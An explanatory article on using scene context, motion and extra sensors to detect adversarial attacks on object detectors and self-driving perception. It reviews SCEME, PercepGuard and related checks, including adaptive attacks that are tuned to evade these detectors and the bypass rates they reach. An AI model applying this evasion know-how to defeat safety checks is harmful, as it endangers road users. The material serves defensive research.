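# Context-aware machine learning as a defence against distribution shift and adversarial inputs

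## What is context, and why might it make a model more robust?

In context-aware machine learning, a model interprets an item using information about its surroundings as well as the item itself. For example, a car's camera system may read a road sign using the street around it, the previous second of video or the readings of a second sensor. Researchers first added such information to make recognition more accurate. They later used it as a defence, because models that rely on the item alone tend to fail on data that differ from their training data and on data that somebody has altered to cause a mistake.

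Context is any information beyond an item that bears on what the item is. The zebra crossing next to a sign is context for the sign. The rest of a chat is context for one message in it, and other scans from the same machine may be context for one hospital scan.

### Shifted data and tampered data

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. One occurs, for example, when a model trained to read X-rays in one hospital is used in another with a different machine and different patients. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the usual formal statement, P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y), where x is the features of an input, y is its correct label, and the subscripts refer to the two sets of data. An environment is a setting whose data share one distribution, such as a single hospital or camera.

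The difference can sit in several places. The inputs may change while their relation to the labels stays put, as when the new hospital's machine produces darker images. The labels may change in frequency, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. Or the relation itself may change, so that the same image now deserves a different label, for example after doctors redefine a disease. Most real shifts mix these, in Groh's account, and some are hard to see at all. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, they followed the original procedures closely, and existing models still did 3% to 15% worse on the new pictures. (Groh uses the word "context" more broadly, for the circumstances that produced a dataset in the first place.)

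An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model err. A common example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a person still recognises but a vulnerable model classifies as a speed limit sign. Groh treats such inputs as a special case of out-of-distribution data, which is data of a kind the training set did not cover. This describes the input fairly but leaves out the attacker. Unlike a new X-ray machine, which can also produce out-of-distribution data, an attacker can study the model and try again after a fix.

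How much an attacker can do depends partly on what they know. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it pictures and read its answers, as any customer of an online service can. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the network's design but not the numerical parameters it learned in training.

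In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it, for instance by choosing stickers that fool both the sign reader and the alarm attached to it. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box. But in practice an experimenter can give the attacker full knowledge of the sign reader and none of the alarm, and still call the test white-box, so evaluating any defence requires checking which parts of the system the attacker knew.

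### Evidence for a prediction, or a check on one

Interest in context owes much to research on human vision. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed people drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds. People missed 45.0% of target objects that broke the rules of the scene, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen, compared with 24.9% of those in a normal position. When Oliva and Torralba reviewed the field in *The role of context in object recognition*, researchers still disagreed about whether the scene changes what people see or only what they are inclined to guess.

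A model can use context as extra evidence for its predictions. Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, illustrate the need for context with a blurred street photograph. Viewers report seeing a car and a pedestrian, although the "pedestrian" is the car's shape rotated by 90 degrees. The blob's pixels are not enough to identify it, so viewers rely on its orientation and the street around it. Torralba and Sinha proposed using the background alone to estimate which objects a picture probably contains, where they probably are, and how large they probably are.

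Murphy, Torralba and colleagues, in *Object detection and localization using local and global features*, measured how much context adds to object detection. They built one detector that examines small windows of an image and another that uses the "gist", a coarse summary of texture and layout across the whole image, and tested both on 537 photographs. They scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

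For deciding whether a picture contained a pedestrian, the windows scored 0.78, the gist 0.79 and the two together 0.85. For keyboards, the windows scored 0.81, the gist 0.90 and the two together 0.91. These were small detectors from the 2000s, and the figures are dated. Still, the gist scored 0.90 without examining a keyboard, presumably by recognising the sort of room that has one, and that evidence will mislead the system when the keyboard is in a garden or somebody has cleared the desk. The gist alone did worse than the windows at locating keyboards. On a 0-to-1 score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, the gist got 0.33, the windows 0.51 and the two together 0.60.

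The other use of context is to check a prediction the model has already made. After the model labels an object, a separate test compares the label with the surroundings and raises an alarm if the two disagree. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, proposed such a check for tampered objects. Stop signs tend to appear with stop lines and zebra crossings, so the label "speed limit" is suspicious in a scene that has both. They reported a ROC-AUC above 0.95 for distinguishing tampered regions from harmless ones in most of their tests. Because the check does not supply the correct label, something else must then handle the case, perhaps a human driver or a rule that slows the car down.

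The online text *ROC Curves and AUC* points out that AUC depends only on how a detector ranks its cases. An operator therefore can't tell from a high AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that also depends on the threshold above which the system sounds the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system flags at that threshold. If it flags 3 of 100 untouched signs, the rate is 3%.

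### The stop sign in numbers

A short formula from probability theory shows what context can contribute. Let y be the label, x the object's appearance and c its context. Then

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(x | y) P(y | c)

The left side is the probability of a label given everything in view. P(x | y) is the probability that an object of kind y looks like this one, and P(y | c) is the probability of finding that kind of object in such surroundings. A model can estimate P(y | c) from co-occurrence, which is how often two kinds of object appear in the same scene. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each candidate label is its product divided by the sum of the products for all candidates.

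The formula is a simplification. Torralba and Sinha start from the exact version, in which the appearance term is P(x | y, c) and so also depends on the context. Dropping c from that term assumes that x and c are independent given y. Once we know that the object is a stop sign, for example, seeing the street should not help us predict how the sign will look. This is never quite true, and Torralba and Sinha mention lighting and pose as exceptions. Dusk, for instance, darkens both the sign and the street. A model that ignores this link may treat the effects of a single shadow, or of one sticker on the camera lens, as two independent pieces of evidence.

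Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign at a crossing. All numbers from here on are invented. The stickers make the sign look 9 to 1 like a speed limit sign, but at crossings of this sort stop signs are 50 times as common as speed limit signs. The products are 1 × 50 for "stop" and 9 × 1 for "speed limit", so the probability of "stop" is 50/59, or about 85%. Based on appearance alone, it would be 10%. Context helps here because the attacker changed the sign but not the street. The approach is promising because an attacker who controls one object often does not control its surroundings.

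But suppose the attacker also changes the context so that it favours neither label. The products become 1 × 1 and 9 × 1, and the probability of "stop" falls to 10%, even though the sign itself is no more convincing than before.

Context can also cause errors when there is no attacker. A genuine speed limit sign, worn or partly behind a branch, could have the same 9-to-1 appearance and stand at the same crossing. The model would again compute 85% for "stop", wrongly overruling the correct evidence from its camera. More accurate calculation would not prevent this error, because the model receives the same x and c as it did from the tampered stop sign. It would need more information to tell the two signs apart.

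A consistency check uses the same numbers differently. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the label suggested by appearance has a probability below 5% in its context. "Speed limit" has a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, at the crossing, so the check raises an alarm. In the neutral context the probability is 50%, so it does not. The table adds two signs whose appearance is far less ambiguous, with odds of 1,000 to 1.

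| Sign and setting | Odds for "speed limit" from appearance | Context as evidence: probability of "stop" | Context as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered stop sign at the crossing | 9 to 1 | 85% (right label) | Alarm, correctly |
| Tampered stop sign, context made neutral | 9 to 1 | 10% (wrong label) | No alarm, attack missed |
| Worn speed limit sign at the crossing | 9 to 1 | 85% (wrong label) | False alarm |
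| Clean speed limit sign at the crossing | 1,000 to 1 | 5% (right label) | False alarm |
| Heavily tampered stop sign at the crossing | 1,000 to 1 | 5% (wrong label) | Alarm, correctly |

When a model uses context as evidence, a strong enough appearance outweighs it. This is the right result for a real speed limit sign, but a disastrous one for a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the model is just as confident it is a speed limit sign. Using context as evidence therefore protects only against attacks of limited strength, and a white-box attacker is well placed to exceed that limit. The simple check ignores the strength of the appearance, so it catches the strong attack but also flags every real speed limit sign at such a crossing.

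One harmless sign in 51 is a speed limit sign, so the check's false positive rate is about 2% even if the model reads every untouched sign correctly. If attacks are much rarer than that, most alarms will be false. For example, if one sign in 10,000 carries an attacker's stickers, the check produces about 196 false alarms for each true one.

Designers can shift the balance between appearance and context. When Murphy and colleagues combined their detectors to locate objects, they raised the window detector's probability to the power of 0.5 before multiplying it by the gist's, because separately trained detectors may differ in how confident they are. They also preferred this form because it does not assume that the two sources are independent. In the sign example, the same exponent reduces the appearance odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1 and raises the probability of "stop" from 85% to 94%, which weakens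 the attack further. But it also reduces odds of 1,000 to 1 to about 32 to 1, so the model gives "stop" a probability of 61% when it sees an untampered speed limit sign, and misclassifies it.

The figure of 50 is specific to one environment. In a town that often posts speed limits at its crossings, stop signs might be only twice as common there as speed limit signs, and the probability of "stop" for a sign with the 9-to-1 appearance would be 2/11, or 18%. A model that still uses the old ratio will compute 85%, so context makes it less accurate here than a model that looks at the sign alone. A car that has already passed forty signs in the new town can use them as context to correct the ratio.

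## How can the rest of a scene expose a tampered object?

The stop sign example represented the whole scene with one invented number, which was how much more common stop signs are than speed limit signs at a crossing. A real photograph holds many objects, a background and often several overlapping views of the same object, and a practical check has to turn all of this into one decision. The 2020 check by Li and colleagues does this with a system called SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl). SCEME is added to an existing object detector and learns what usually surrounds each kind of object from ordinary photographs, without needing examples of attacks.

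### How SCEME works

The detector underneath is Faster R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects in two stages. The first stage proposes rectangular regions that may contain an object, often several for the same one. The second stage labels each region, for example as "car" or "background". Li and colleagues assume an attacker with white-box access to the detector, who alters a single object or patch of background and targets the labelling stage. The attacker may have any of three goals:

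- A miscategorising attack gives an object the wrong label, as when a stop sign becomes a speed limit sign.
- A hiding attack makes the detector overlook an object, either because it takes the object for background or because it has too little confidence in any other label.
- An appearing attack makes the detector report an object where there is only background.

SCEME turns the picture into a graph. Each proposed region is a node, one extra node represents the whole scene, and every node connects to every other. A region's node starts with a feature vector, r, of 4,096 numbers that Faster R-CNN computes to summarise the region. The nodes then pass messages to one another, so each region's description comes to depend on the rest of the picture.

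Li and colleagues list four kinds of context that these messages can carry. Same-object context links overlapping regions on one object, which should all get the same label. Object-object context covers which things appear together, and at what relative positions and sizes. Object-background context links an object to the background regions around it, such as a boat to water. Object-scene context links an object to the whole image. The training data don't label these relations, so an attention mechanism compares the location, size and appearance of each pair of regions and computes how much one should influence the other.

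The messages pass through gated recurrent units (GRUs), small network components that merge an incoming message with a stored vector. For a region with features r and an incoming message v, the usual form of the unit computes

r′ = γᵤ ⊙ r + (1 − γᵤ) ⊙ r̃

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gates γᵣ and γᵤ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The unit filters a copy of r with the reset gate γᵣ, then combines it with v to compute r̃, a candidate replacement for r. The update gate γᵤ sets how much of r to keep, so an entry of 0.9 keeps 90% of the region's own value and takes 10% from the candidate. SCEME uses one GRU for messages from other regions and another for the message from the scene node, and averages their outputs.

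The gates record how strongly the surroundings revised the description of a region, and in which entries. SCEME therefore joins them to the original features to form what Li and colleagues call a context profile:

x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two GRUs. Li and colleagues train the GRUs on ordinary object detection and keep Faster R-CNN's weights fixed. During training they blank out random parts of the region features, which encourages the GRUs to rely on the surroundings.

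The last component is a set of autoencoders, one for each class of object. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here, each one compresses a profile from 20,480 numbers to seven. An autoencoder trained only on the profiles of cars rebuilds those fairly well, because it has learned their regularities, and does worse on anything else.

During detection, SCEME uses the autoencoder that matches the label the detector gave a region. If stickers make the detector label a stop sign "car", SCEME passes the region's profile to the car autoencoder, which is trained on the features of cars and the gate values that go with their usual surroundings. The rebuilt profile differs from the original by more than usual, and SCEME raises an alarm if this reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A separate autoencoder for "background" helps detect hiding attacks,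 because the region containing a hidden object is labelled as background but its profile does not look like background.

The simple check on the stop sign tested only whether a label suited its surroundings. SCEME also uses the object itself, because its profile includes r, so it is harder to tell what the context contributes.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two public collections of labelled photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories and an average of 2.3 objects per picture, while MS COCO has 80 categories and an average of 7.7. Some COCO categories had too few examples to train an autoencoder, so the COCO tests cover eleven categories and the background.

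The digital attacks added faint noise inside the outline of one object. The physical attacks imitated printed stickers by adding them to the image files. The researchers argue that this favours the attacker, who then controls exactly how the camera captures the pattern. For comparison, they used feature squeezing, a check that ignores context. It reduces the number of colours in an image, blurs it slightly, and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes much.

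The table gives ROC-AUC for three methods, with PASCAL VOC before the slash and MS COCO after it. "Region features only" is a version of SCEME whose autoencoders take r as input, but none of the gates.

| Attack | Feature squeezing | Region features only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, miscategorising | 0.724 / 0.681 | 0.866 / 0.901 | 0.938 / 0.959 |
| Digital, hiding | 0.620 / 0.682 | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.981 / 0.984 |
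| Digital, appearing | 0.597 / 0.578 | 0.828 / 0.810 | 0.869 / 0.886 |
| Physical, miscategorising | 0.779 / 0.699 | 0.947 / 0.972 | 0.973 / 0.989 |
| Physical, hiding | 0.661 / 0.687 | 0.964 / 0.954 | 0.976 / 0.968 |
| Physical, appearing | 0.653 / 0.540 | 0.927 / 0.971 | 0.970 / 0.989 |

SCEME scored between 0.869 and 0.989, and feature squeezing between 0.540 and 0.779. Feature squeezing may have scored lower partly because it was designed for whole images, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to single regions with their own classifier. According to the *Supplementary Material for “Connecting the Dots”*, that classifier labelled 95.6% of clean regions correctly on PASCAL VOC but only 87.1% on COCO.

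Li and colleagues also tested each method on 1,000 tampered stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN misclassified. They set each method's threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate on clean regions, then measured recall, the share of tampered signs the method detected.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
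| Region features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| Full SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

SCEME looks less effective by these figures than by its AUCs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 46% of the tampered signs. That rate is measured per region, and Faster R-CNN can propose hundreds of regions in a picture, so the share of harmless pictures that trigger an alarm would be higher than 0.1%.

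This test also differs from the example that motivated it. COCO has no category for speed limit signs, so none of the 1,000 stop signs can have been labelled as one. The other categories with autoencoders include cars, chairs, bowls, giraffes and zebras. A stop sign labelled as a giraffe is presumably easier to catch than one labelled as a speed limit sign, because a speed limit sign fits a street scene.

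The attackers in these tests knew the detector but did not try to evade SCEME. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) lists ADC, a 2022 attack intended to evade context consistency checks.

### How much does the explicit context add?

Removing the gates lowers the AUC by 0.005 to 0.076. The loss is smallest for hiding attacks and largest for digital miscategorising and appearing attacks. On the stop signs, the gates raise recall by 21 percentage points when the false positive rate is 0.1% but by only 2 points when it is 10%. So the gates help most at strict thresholds, which an operator would want for a system that examines thousands of signs a day.

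Context may contribute more than the comparison with region features alone suggests because, as Li and colleagues point out, those features already contain some context. Each layer of a network like Faster R-CNN combines values from a slightly larger area than the layer before, until a single value can depend on the entire image. The features of a stop sign may therefore reflect the zebra crossing next to it before any message passing begins. *ContextShift* (2026) describes the same tendency in modern detectors, which exploit backgrounds and co-occurring objects that predict a label in the training data. The comparison therefore measures only what is gained by modelling relations explicitly. To measure the whole contribution of context, an experimenter would need features from a version of the image with everything around the object blanked out.

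But the region features may also expose tampering for reasons that have little to do with context. An attacker who alters a stop sign just enough for the detector to label it "car" has not necessarily given it the features of a typical car. The car autoencoder can then fail to rebuild the profile because the object's own features are unusual for a car.

The supplementary results suggest that SCEME does not depend mainly on neighbouring objects, such as those that usually appear near a sign. For digital miscategorisation attacks on pictures with only one object, it scored 0.927 in PASCAL VOC and 0.976 in COCO, and its score was no higher for pictures with more objects in either collection. The background and the scene as a whole can still help when an object is alone.

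Agreement among overlapping views of the same object seems to help more. On PASCAL VOC, SCEME's AUC for detecting digital miscategorisation attacks rose from 0.830 for objects with one to three proposed regions to 0.950 for those with nine to twelve. Feature squeezing showed no such trend. However, more regions also give SCEME more chances to detect an attack, because Li and colleagues count an object as caught if SCEME flags any of its regions.

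Appearing attacks fit the same pattern. An invented object was easier to catch when it overlapped a real one, because the regions around it then had contradictory labels. SCEME's AUC for digital attacks on PASCAL VOC was 0.748 with no overlap and 0.924 with an overlap of 40% to 50%.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler check that uses only co-occurrence counts to test whether a label agrees with the other labels in the picture. It scored between 0.546 and 0.810 against miscategorising attacks, and it cannot detect hiding or appearing attacks because the counts do not cover background. On COCO, it did worse than feature squeezing.

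### A scene as a sentence

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, published a year later by Yin, Li and colleagues at the same university, is a better test of co-occurrence because its score comes from context alone. SCEME uses the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it needs retraining whenever that network changes, and it does not fit detectors such as YOLO, which find and label objects in a single pass. Yin and colleagues wanted a check that would work with any detector, so they used only the detector's output, a list of labels and positions. The check has no access to pixels, so it cannot rely on odd-looking features to detect an attack.

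They divide the picture into a grid of three by three cells and turn each detected object into a "word" made of its category and the cell that contains its centre. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories and so needs 180 words, while COCO needs 720. The words, ordered by cell, form a sentence for the picture. One example has an elephant in the middle row, a car in the bottom middle cell, and a car and a truck in the bottom right cell.

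A language model then learns which sentences are normal. Yin and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on sentences made from the correct labels of the two datasets. To check a new picture, they hide one word at a time and ask the model how well the detector's word suits the gap. The lowest score becomes the score of the whole picture:

score(s) = minᵢ f(wᵢ | the other words in s)

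Here f is the model's confidence in the word wᵢ, or zero if the word is not among its predictions. A picture with a bus and a toothbrush gets a low score because the model assigns little or no confidence to "toothbrush" appearing with a bus. The check raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks for most combinations of dataset and goal, with noise across the whole image, and left out pictures with only one object. For misclassification and appearing attacks, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90 with both Faster R-CNN and YOLO. So labels and rough positions are enough to expose many attacks. They worked much better than the earlier counts suggested, although the two studies tested different pictures and attacks.

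An object's position helps expose tampering, as do the other objects in the scene. When Yin and colleagues ignored the grid cells in scoring, the AUC on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for misclassification and from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding.

The method has limited success against hiding attacks. Its AUC was 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and 0.55 on COCO, where it was little better than guessing. The check can detect a missing object only through its effect on the remaining words. If a picture has seven or eight objects, the sentence is usually still ordinary without one of them. Feature squeezing, which otherwise did badly in these tests, had an AUC of 0.74 on the hiding attacks against Faster R-CNN on COCO.

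To compare the sentence check with SCEME, Yin and colleagues scored each picture by the highest reconstruction error among its regions. On PASCAL VOC, SCEME reached 0.93 for misclassification, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing attacks, while the sentence check reached 0.88, 0.74 and 0.88. The large gap for hiding is unsurprising, since SCEME can still examine the hidden object's region, while the sentence doesn't mention the object. However, the sentence check caught an attack that SCEME missed, in which a horse was turned into a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders gave too much weight to visual features in that case and too little to context.

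A false label that fits the scene passes the sentence check. If an attack causes a bus to be labelled as a car, the street scene still looks ordinary. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors are likely to do less harm, because a self-driving vehicle should avoid a car just as it avoids a bus. This is reasonable for buses and cars but does not hold in general. If a system reads a red traffic light as green, the label still fits the junction, and the error could kill someone. COCO's categories do not record the colour of a traffic light, so the tests could not include this case.

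### Cropped views and photo searches

Other researchers applied the same idea to tasks in which "context" means something slightly different. In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or sky. It bases each label partly on the surrounding pixels, so cropping the image changes the information it has to work with. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) used this to detect attacks two years before SCEME. The method cuts two overlapping patches from random places in an image, runs the model on each, and compares the labels where the patches overlap. The labels mostly agree in a clean street scene but often disagree in an attacked one, because the attacker tuned the noise to the full image and its effect weakens when part of that image is missing.

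Xiao and colleagues reported an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97 with a single pair of patches, against one of the two attack methods on a set of German street scenes. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 1.00 in every setting they reported. They also tried an adaptive attack, which tuned the noise to a random selection of patches as well as to the full picture, and the AUC stayed close to 1.00. They attribute this to the defender drawing new patches at random each time, so that the attacker cannot prepare for all of them.

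A rival check that blurred the image and compared the labels before and after did about as well against ordinary attacks. Against an adaptive attacker, who knew about the check, its AUC fell as low as 0 in some settings, meaning that every attacked image scored as more consistent than every clean one. This difference between the two checks is the study's most useful result, because ordinary attacks didn't reveal it.

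The success of the patch check still depends on the adaptive attack its designers thought of. The attacks were also extreme, meant to make the model label an entire street as a picture of Hello Kitty or as one uniform class. An attacker who wanted to erase one pedestrian would need to change far fewer labels, and many randomly chosen overlaps would contain none of them.

A person re-identification system takes a photograph of a person and searches a large gallery for pictures of the same person from other cameras. It has no fixed list of classes, so a defender cannot train one autoencoder per class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) used the search results as context in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*. For a clean query, the top 15 results resemble the query and one another, and several independently designed systems return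 many of the same pictures. An attacked query tends to return a mix of different people, and the systems disagree about which ones. Wang and colleagues measured these three kinds of agreement and trained a small classifier on them to tell clean queries from attacked ones.

With four systems, the classifier was 98.5% accurate on Market1501, a standard collection of pedestrian photographs, with an AUC of 0.998. With only the attacked system, it was 95.2% accurate, so most of the signal came from the disorder within one set of results. Unlike SCEME, the classifier needs examples of attacks for training, but its accuracy never fell below 93.7% when it was trained on one attack method and tested on another.

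Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of all the systems in use. An attack designed to keep the results orderly lowered detection accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. A stronger one was designed to make every system return the same wrong person, which would remove most of the disorder. It succeeded on only 211 of 3,368 queries, and the classifier caught 88.6% of those. About 24 queries, or 0.7% of the total, therefore fooled the systems and escaped detection. This is a good result, but it depends on how hard the attacker tried. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not alter the gallery. An attacker who could add pictures to it would control part of the context.

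### Checks from 2026

All of these systems predate 2022, and the models they protected are now old. Recent work keeps the search for disagreement but draws the second opinion from other places. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two models that process the same road image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. The check counts an object as consistent if both models find it in roughly the same place and give it the same label. If the models report N₁ and N₂ objects and agree on M of them, the consistency score of the picture works out as

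C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight and they agree on six, then the score C is (2 × 6)/(10 + 8), or 0.67. A low score triggers the alarm.

Chen and colleagues attacked each of eleven models on 1,000 images from BDD100k, a set of driving videos, and tested thirty pairings. Every pairing had an AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. Under attack, the outputs of similar models differed more than those of very different models, even though an attack on one similar model also harmed the other. An attack on one box-drawing model cut its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18, and cut that of an outline-tracing model with a similar design from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models made different errors, and the box-drawing model reported far more riders and motorcycles that were not there. The outputs of similar models also matched more closely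 on clean images, which made the contrast between clean and attacked images sharper.

These attacks disturbed the entire image and caused errors all over it. A single false label is harder to detect from a score averaged over the whole image. If both models find the same twenty objects and disagree about one sign, C is still 0.95, and Chen and colleagues note that even a threshold of 0.75 would produce false alarms on clean images. They do, however, report that the check caught a physical patch attack on traffic signs in real time. The check also uses context more narrowly than SCEME does, since it would accept an out-of-place object, such as a giraffe at a crossing, as long as both models detected it.

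A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, might be well placed to judge whether a giraffe belongs there, because it has learned far more about ordinary scenes than a language model with 720 words. Recent defences have used such models differently. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image matches a broad set of general text prompts, and train a small classifier to recognise the unusual patterns of matches that attacks produce. They report strong detection of attacks from the training set and "substantial performance" on others. The method compares the image with the prompts rather than comparing an object with the rest of the scene, so it does not check whether the objects belong together.

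*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method for training ordinary sign classifiers with the help of a vision-language model. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a real speed limit sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four standard classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the new method did so in 12. The test was very small, and the researchers left attacks by adaptive adversaries with direct access to the classifier for later work. The method does not flag tampered signs or explicitly compare a sign with its scene.

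If a designer used a vision-language model to judge scenes, an attacker could target that model too. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that controlled lighting can cause such models to misinterpret real scenes. Light falls on both the sign and the street, so one attack could affect the object and its context.

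The judge may also report objects that are not there, even without an attacker. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tested vision-language models on objects that were in a picture, random objects that were not, and absent objects that often accompany the ones in view. The models did worse on this last group because they relied on co-occurrence, but did well on the other two. Such a judge might report a stop line at a crossing because crossings usually have one, and then use that line to decide whether the sign above it is genuine. It might also accept a pedestrian placed at the kerb by an appearing attack as real.

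## How can motion, time and a second sensor expose a false label?

What an object is limits how it can move, how quickly it can change and what a second sensor should register, so a system can test a label against all three. For example, a false pedestrian at the kerb may fit a single image well enough to pass any check on the scene. But a second later, a real pedestrian should still be standing there or have taken a step or two, not be keeping pace with traffic at 50 kilometres an hour.

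Driving systems already collect most of the data such a test needs. A detector draws a box around each object in a frame, and a tracker links the boxes for the same object across frames to form its track. An ordinary system chooses the label from the object's appearance without comparing it with the track.

### Does it move like its label?

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its motion. In their main example, an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a car and displays a pattern that makes a self-driving car behind it label the attacker's car as a person. The self-driving car might then brake hard on a motorway. The attacker's car still moves like a car, so its motion doesn't match the label.

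PercepGuard does not use the pixels. For frame i, its basic version receives only the box

bᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ)

where x and y are the position of the box's centre in the picture, and h and w are its height and width. These four numbers differ a good deal between classes. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and usually lies towards one side of the picture. As the camera car drives forward, a pedestrian on the pavement drifts outwards, while a car ahead tends to stay near the centre.

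A small recurrent network, which processes the boxes in order, keeps a summary g of the track so far and updates it with each new box:

gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

A final layer converts the summary into a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the track's own label, c′. PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from the detector's label, c, and the track has at least a set number of frames.

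Five frames were enough in the tests. Man and colleagues point out that a camera recording 30 frames per second captures five frames in 0.17 seconds. However, their videos had only five frames per second, so the network used almost a second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so it is unclear whether the accuracy would hold.

They trained and tested the network on BDD100K, the set of real driving videos, with five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. The detector was YOLOv3, from 2018. The false positive rate was 5% per tracked object, so a street with twenty objects would produce one false alarm on average. Some of the false alarms presumably come from confusing cars with trucks, which move in much the same way. On videos from the driving simulator Carla, with vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs as the classes, the rate was 8%.

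### What happens when the attacker knows about the check?

Using white-box access to the detector, Man and colleagues simulated patches that make it label a car as a "person". Between 83% and 93% of the attempted attacks made the detector give the wrong label, and PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of those.

They then tried adaptive attacks, in which the patch also had to make the track look like a person's. It could do this by distorting the detector's boxes, for instance from wide to tall. The bypass rate is the share of attempted attacks that fool the detector and also escape the alarm:

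bypass rate = fooling rate × (1 − detection rate)

The table shows the results of the adaptive attacks. The pictures were 416 by 416 pixels, and all the tests on simulated videos used the 60-pixel patch.

| Test | Attacker controls | Fooling rate | Detection rate | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos, boxes only | 20-pixel patch | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Real videos, boxes only | 40-pixel patch | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
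| Real videos, boxes only | 60-pixel patch | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Simulated videos, boxes and speeds | Camera image | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Simulated videos, boxes and speeds | Camera image and lidar | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Simulated videos, boxes and speeds | Camera image and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Simulated videos, boxes and speeds | All three | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

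The lower rows are for a version of PercepGuard that also receives the camera car's velocity, from its speed sensor, and the other object's velocity relative to it, from radar or lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. When two cars drive one behind the other at 30 miles per hour, the car in front is as still in the camera's picture as a pedestrian in front of a parked car, so an attacker only has to change the shape of its box. The camera car's speed removes the ambiguity, because no pedestrian stays a few metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour.

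Detection of the 60-pixel attack rose from 85.7% to 99.4% when the speeds were added, but the two figures come from different videos with different classes, so the speeds may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison uses only the simulated videos, where an attacker who also controlled the speed sensor reduced detection from 99.4% to 85.3%, while control of the lidar reduced it only to 97.9%. Man and colleagues explain that the network can also estimate relative speed from the boxes, because the box of an approaching car grows. It cannot estimate the camera car's own speed this way.

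When the attacker controlled all three sources, PercepGuard detected fewer attacks than the basic version had on the real videos. Extra context gives an attacker more inputs to manipulate, and it helps only if the attacker can't control all of them. Man and colleagues consider a synchronised attack on three sensors extremely difficult. Somebody who broke into the car's internal network could change all the readings digitally, but Man and colleagues exclude this from their threat model.

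Accuracy on harmless videos was about 92% with or without the speeds. A designer who judged the speeds by this measure would therefore have left them out.

The patches also had to stay on the car, which limited how far the attacker could shift the car's box. When Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could alter everything except the sky, the basic version of PercepGuard detected only 42.4% of attacks on the real videos. With trustworthy speeds, PercepGuard detected 96.9% of attacks on the simulated videos.

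### On the road, and in other hands

For the road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on a truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashboard camera. In other runs, a projector in the second vehicle cast the pattern onto the truck. They drove in a parking garage by day and night, and on a campus street only at night, because sunlight overwhelmed both the screen and the projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks using the speed of the second vehicle. In the two it missed, the screen showed ordinary pictures of people while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal walking speed.

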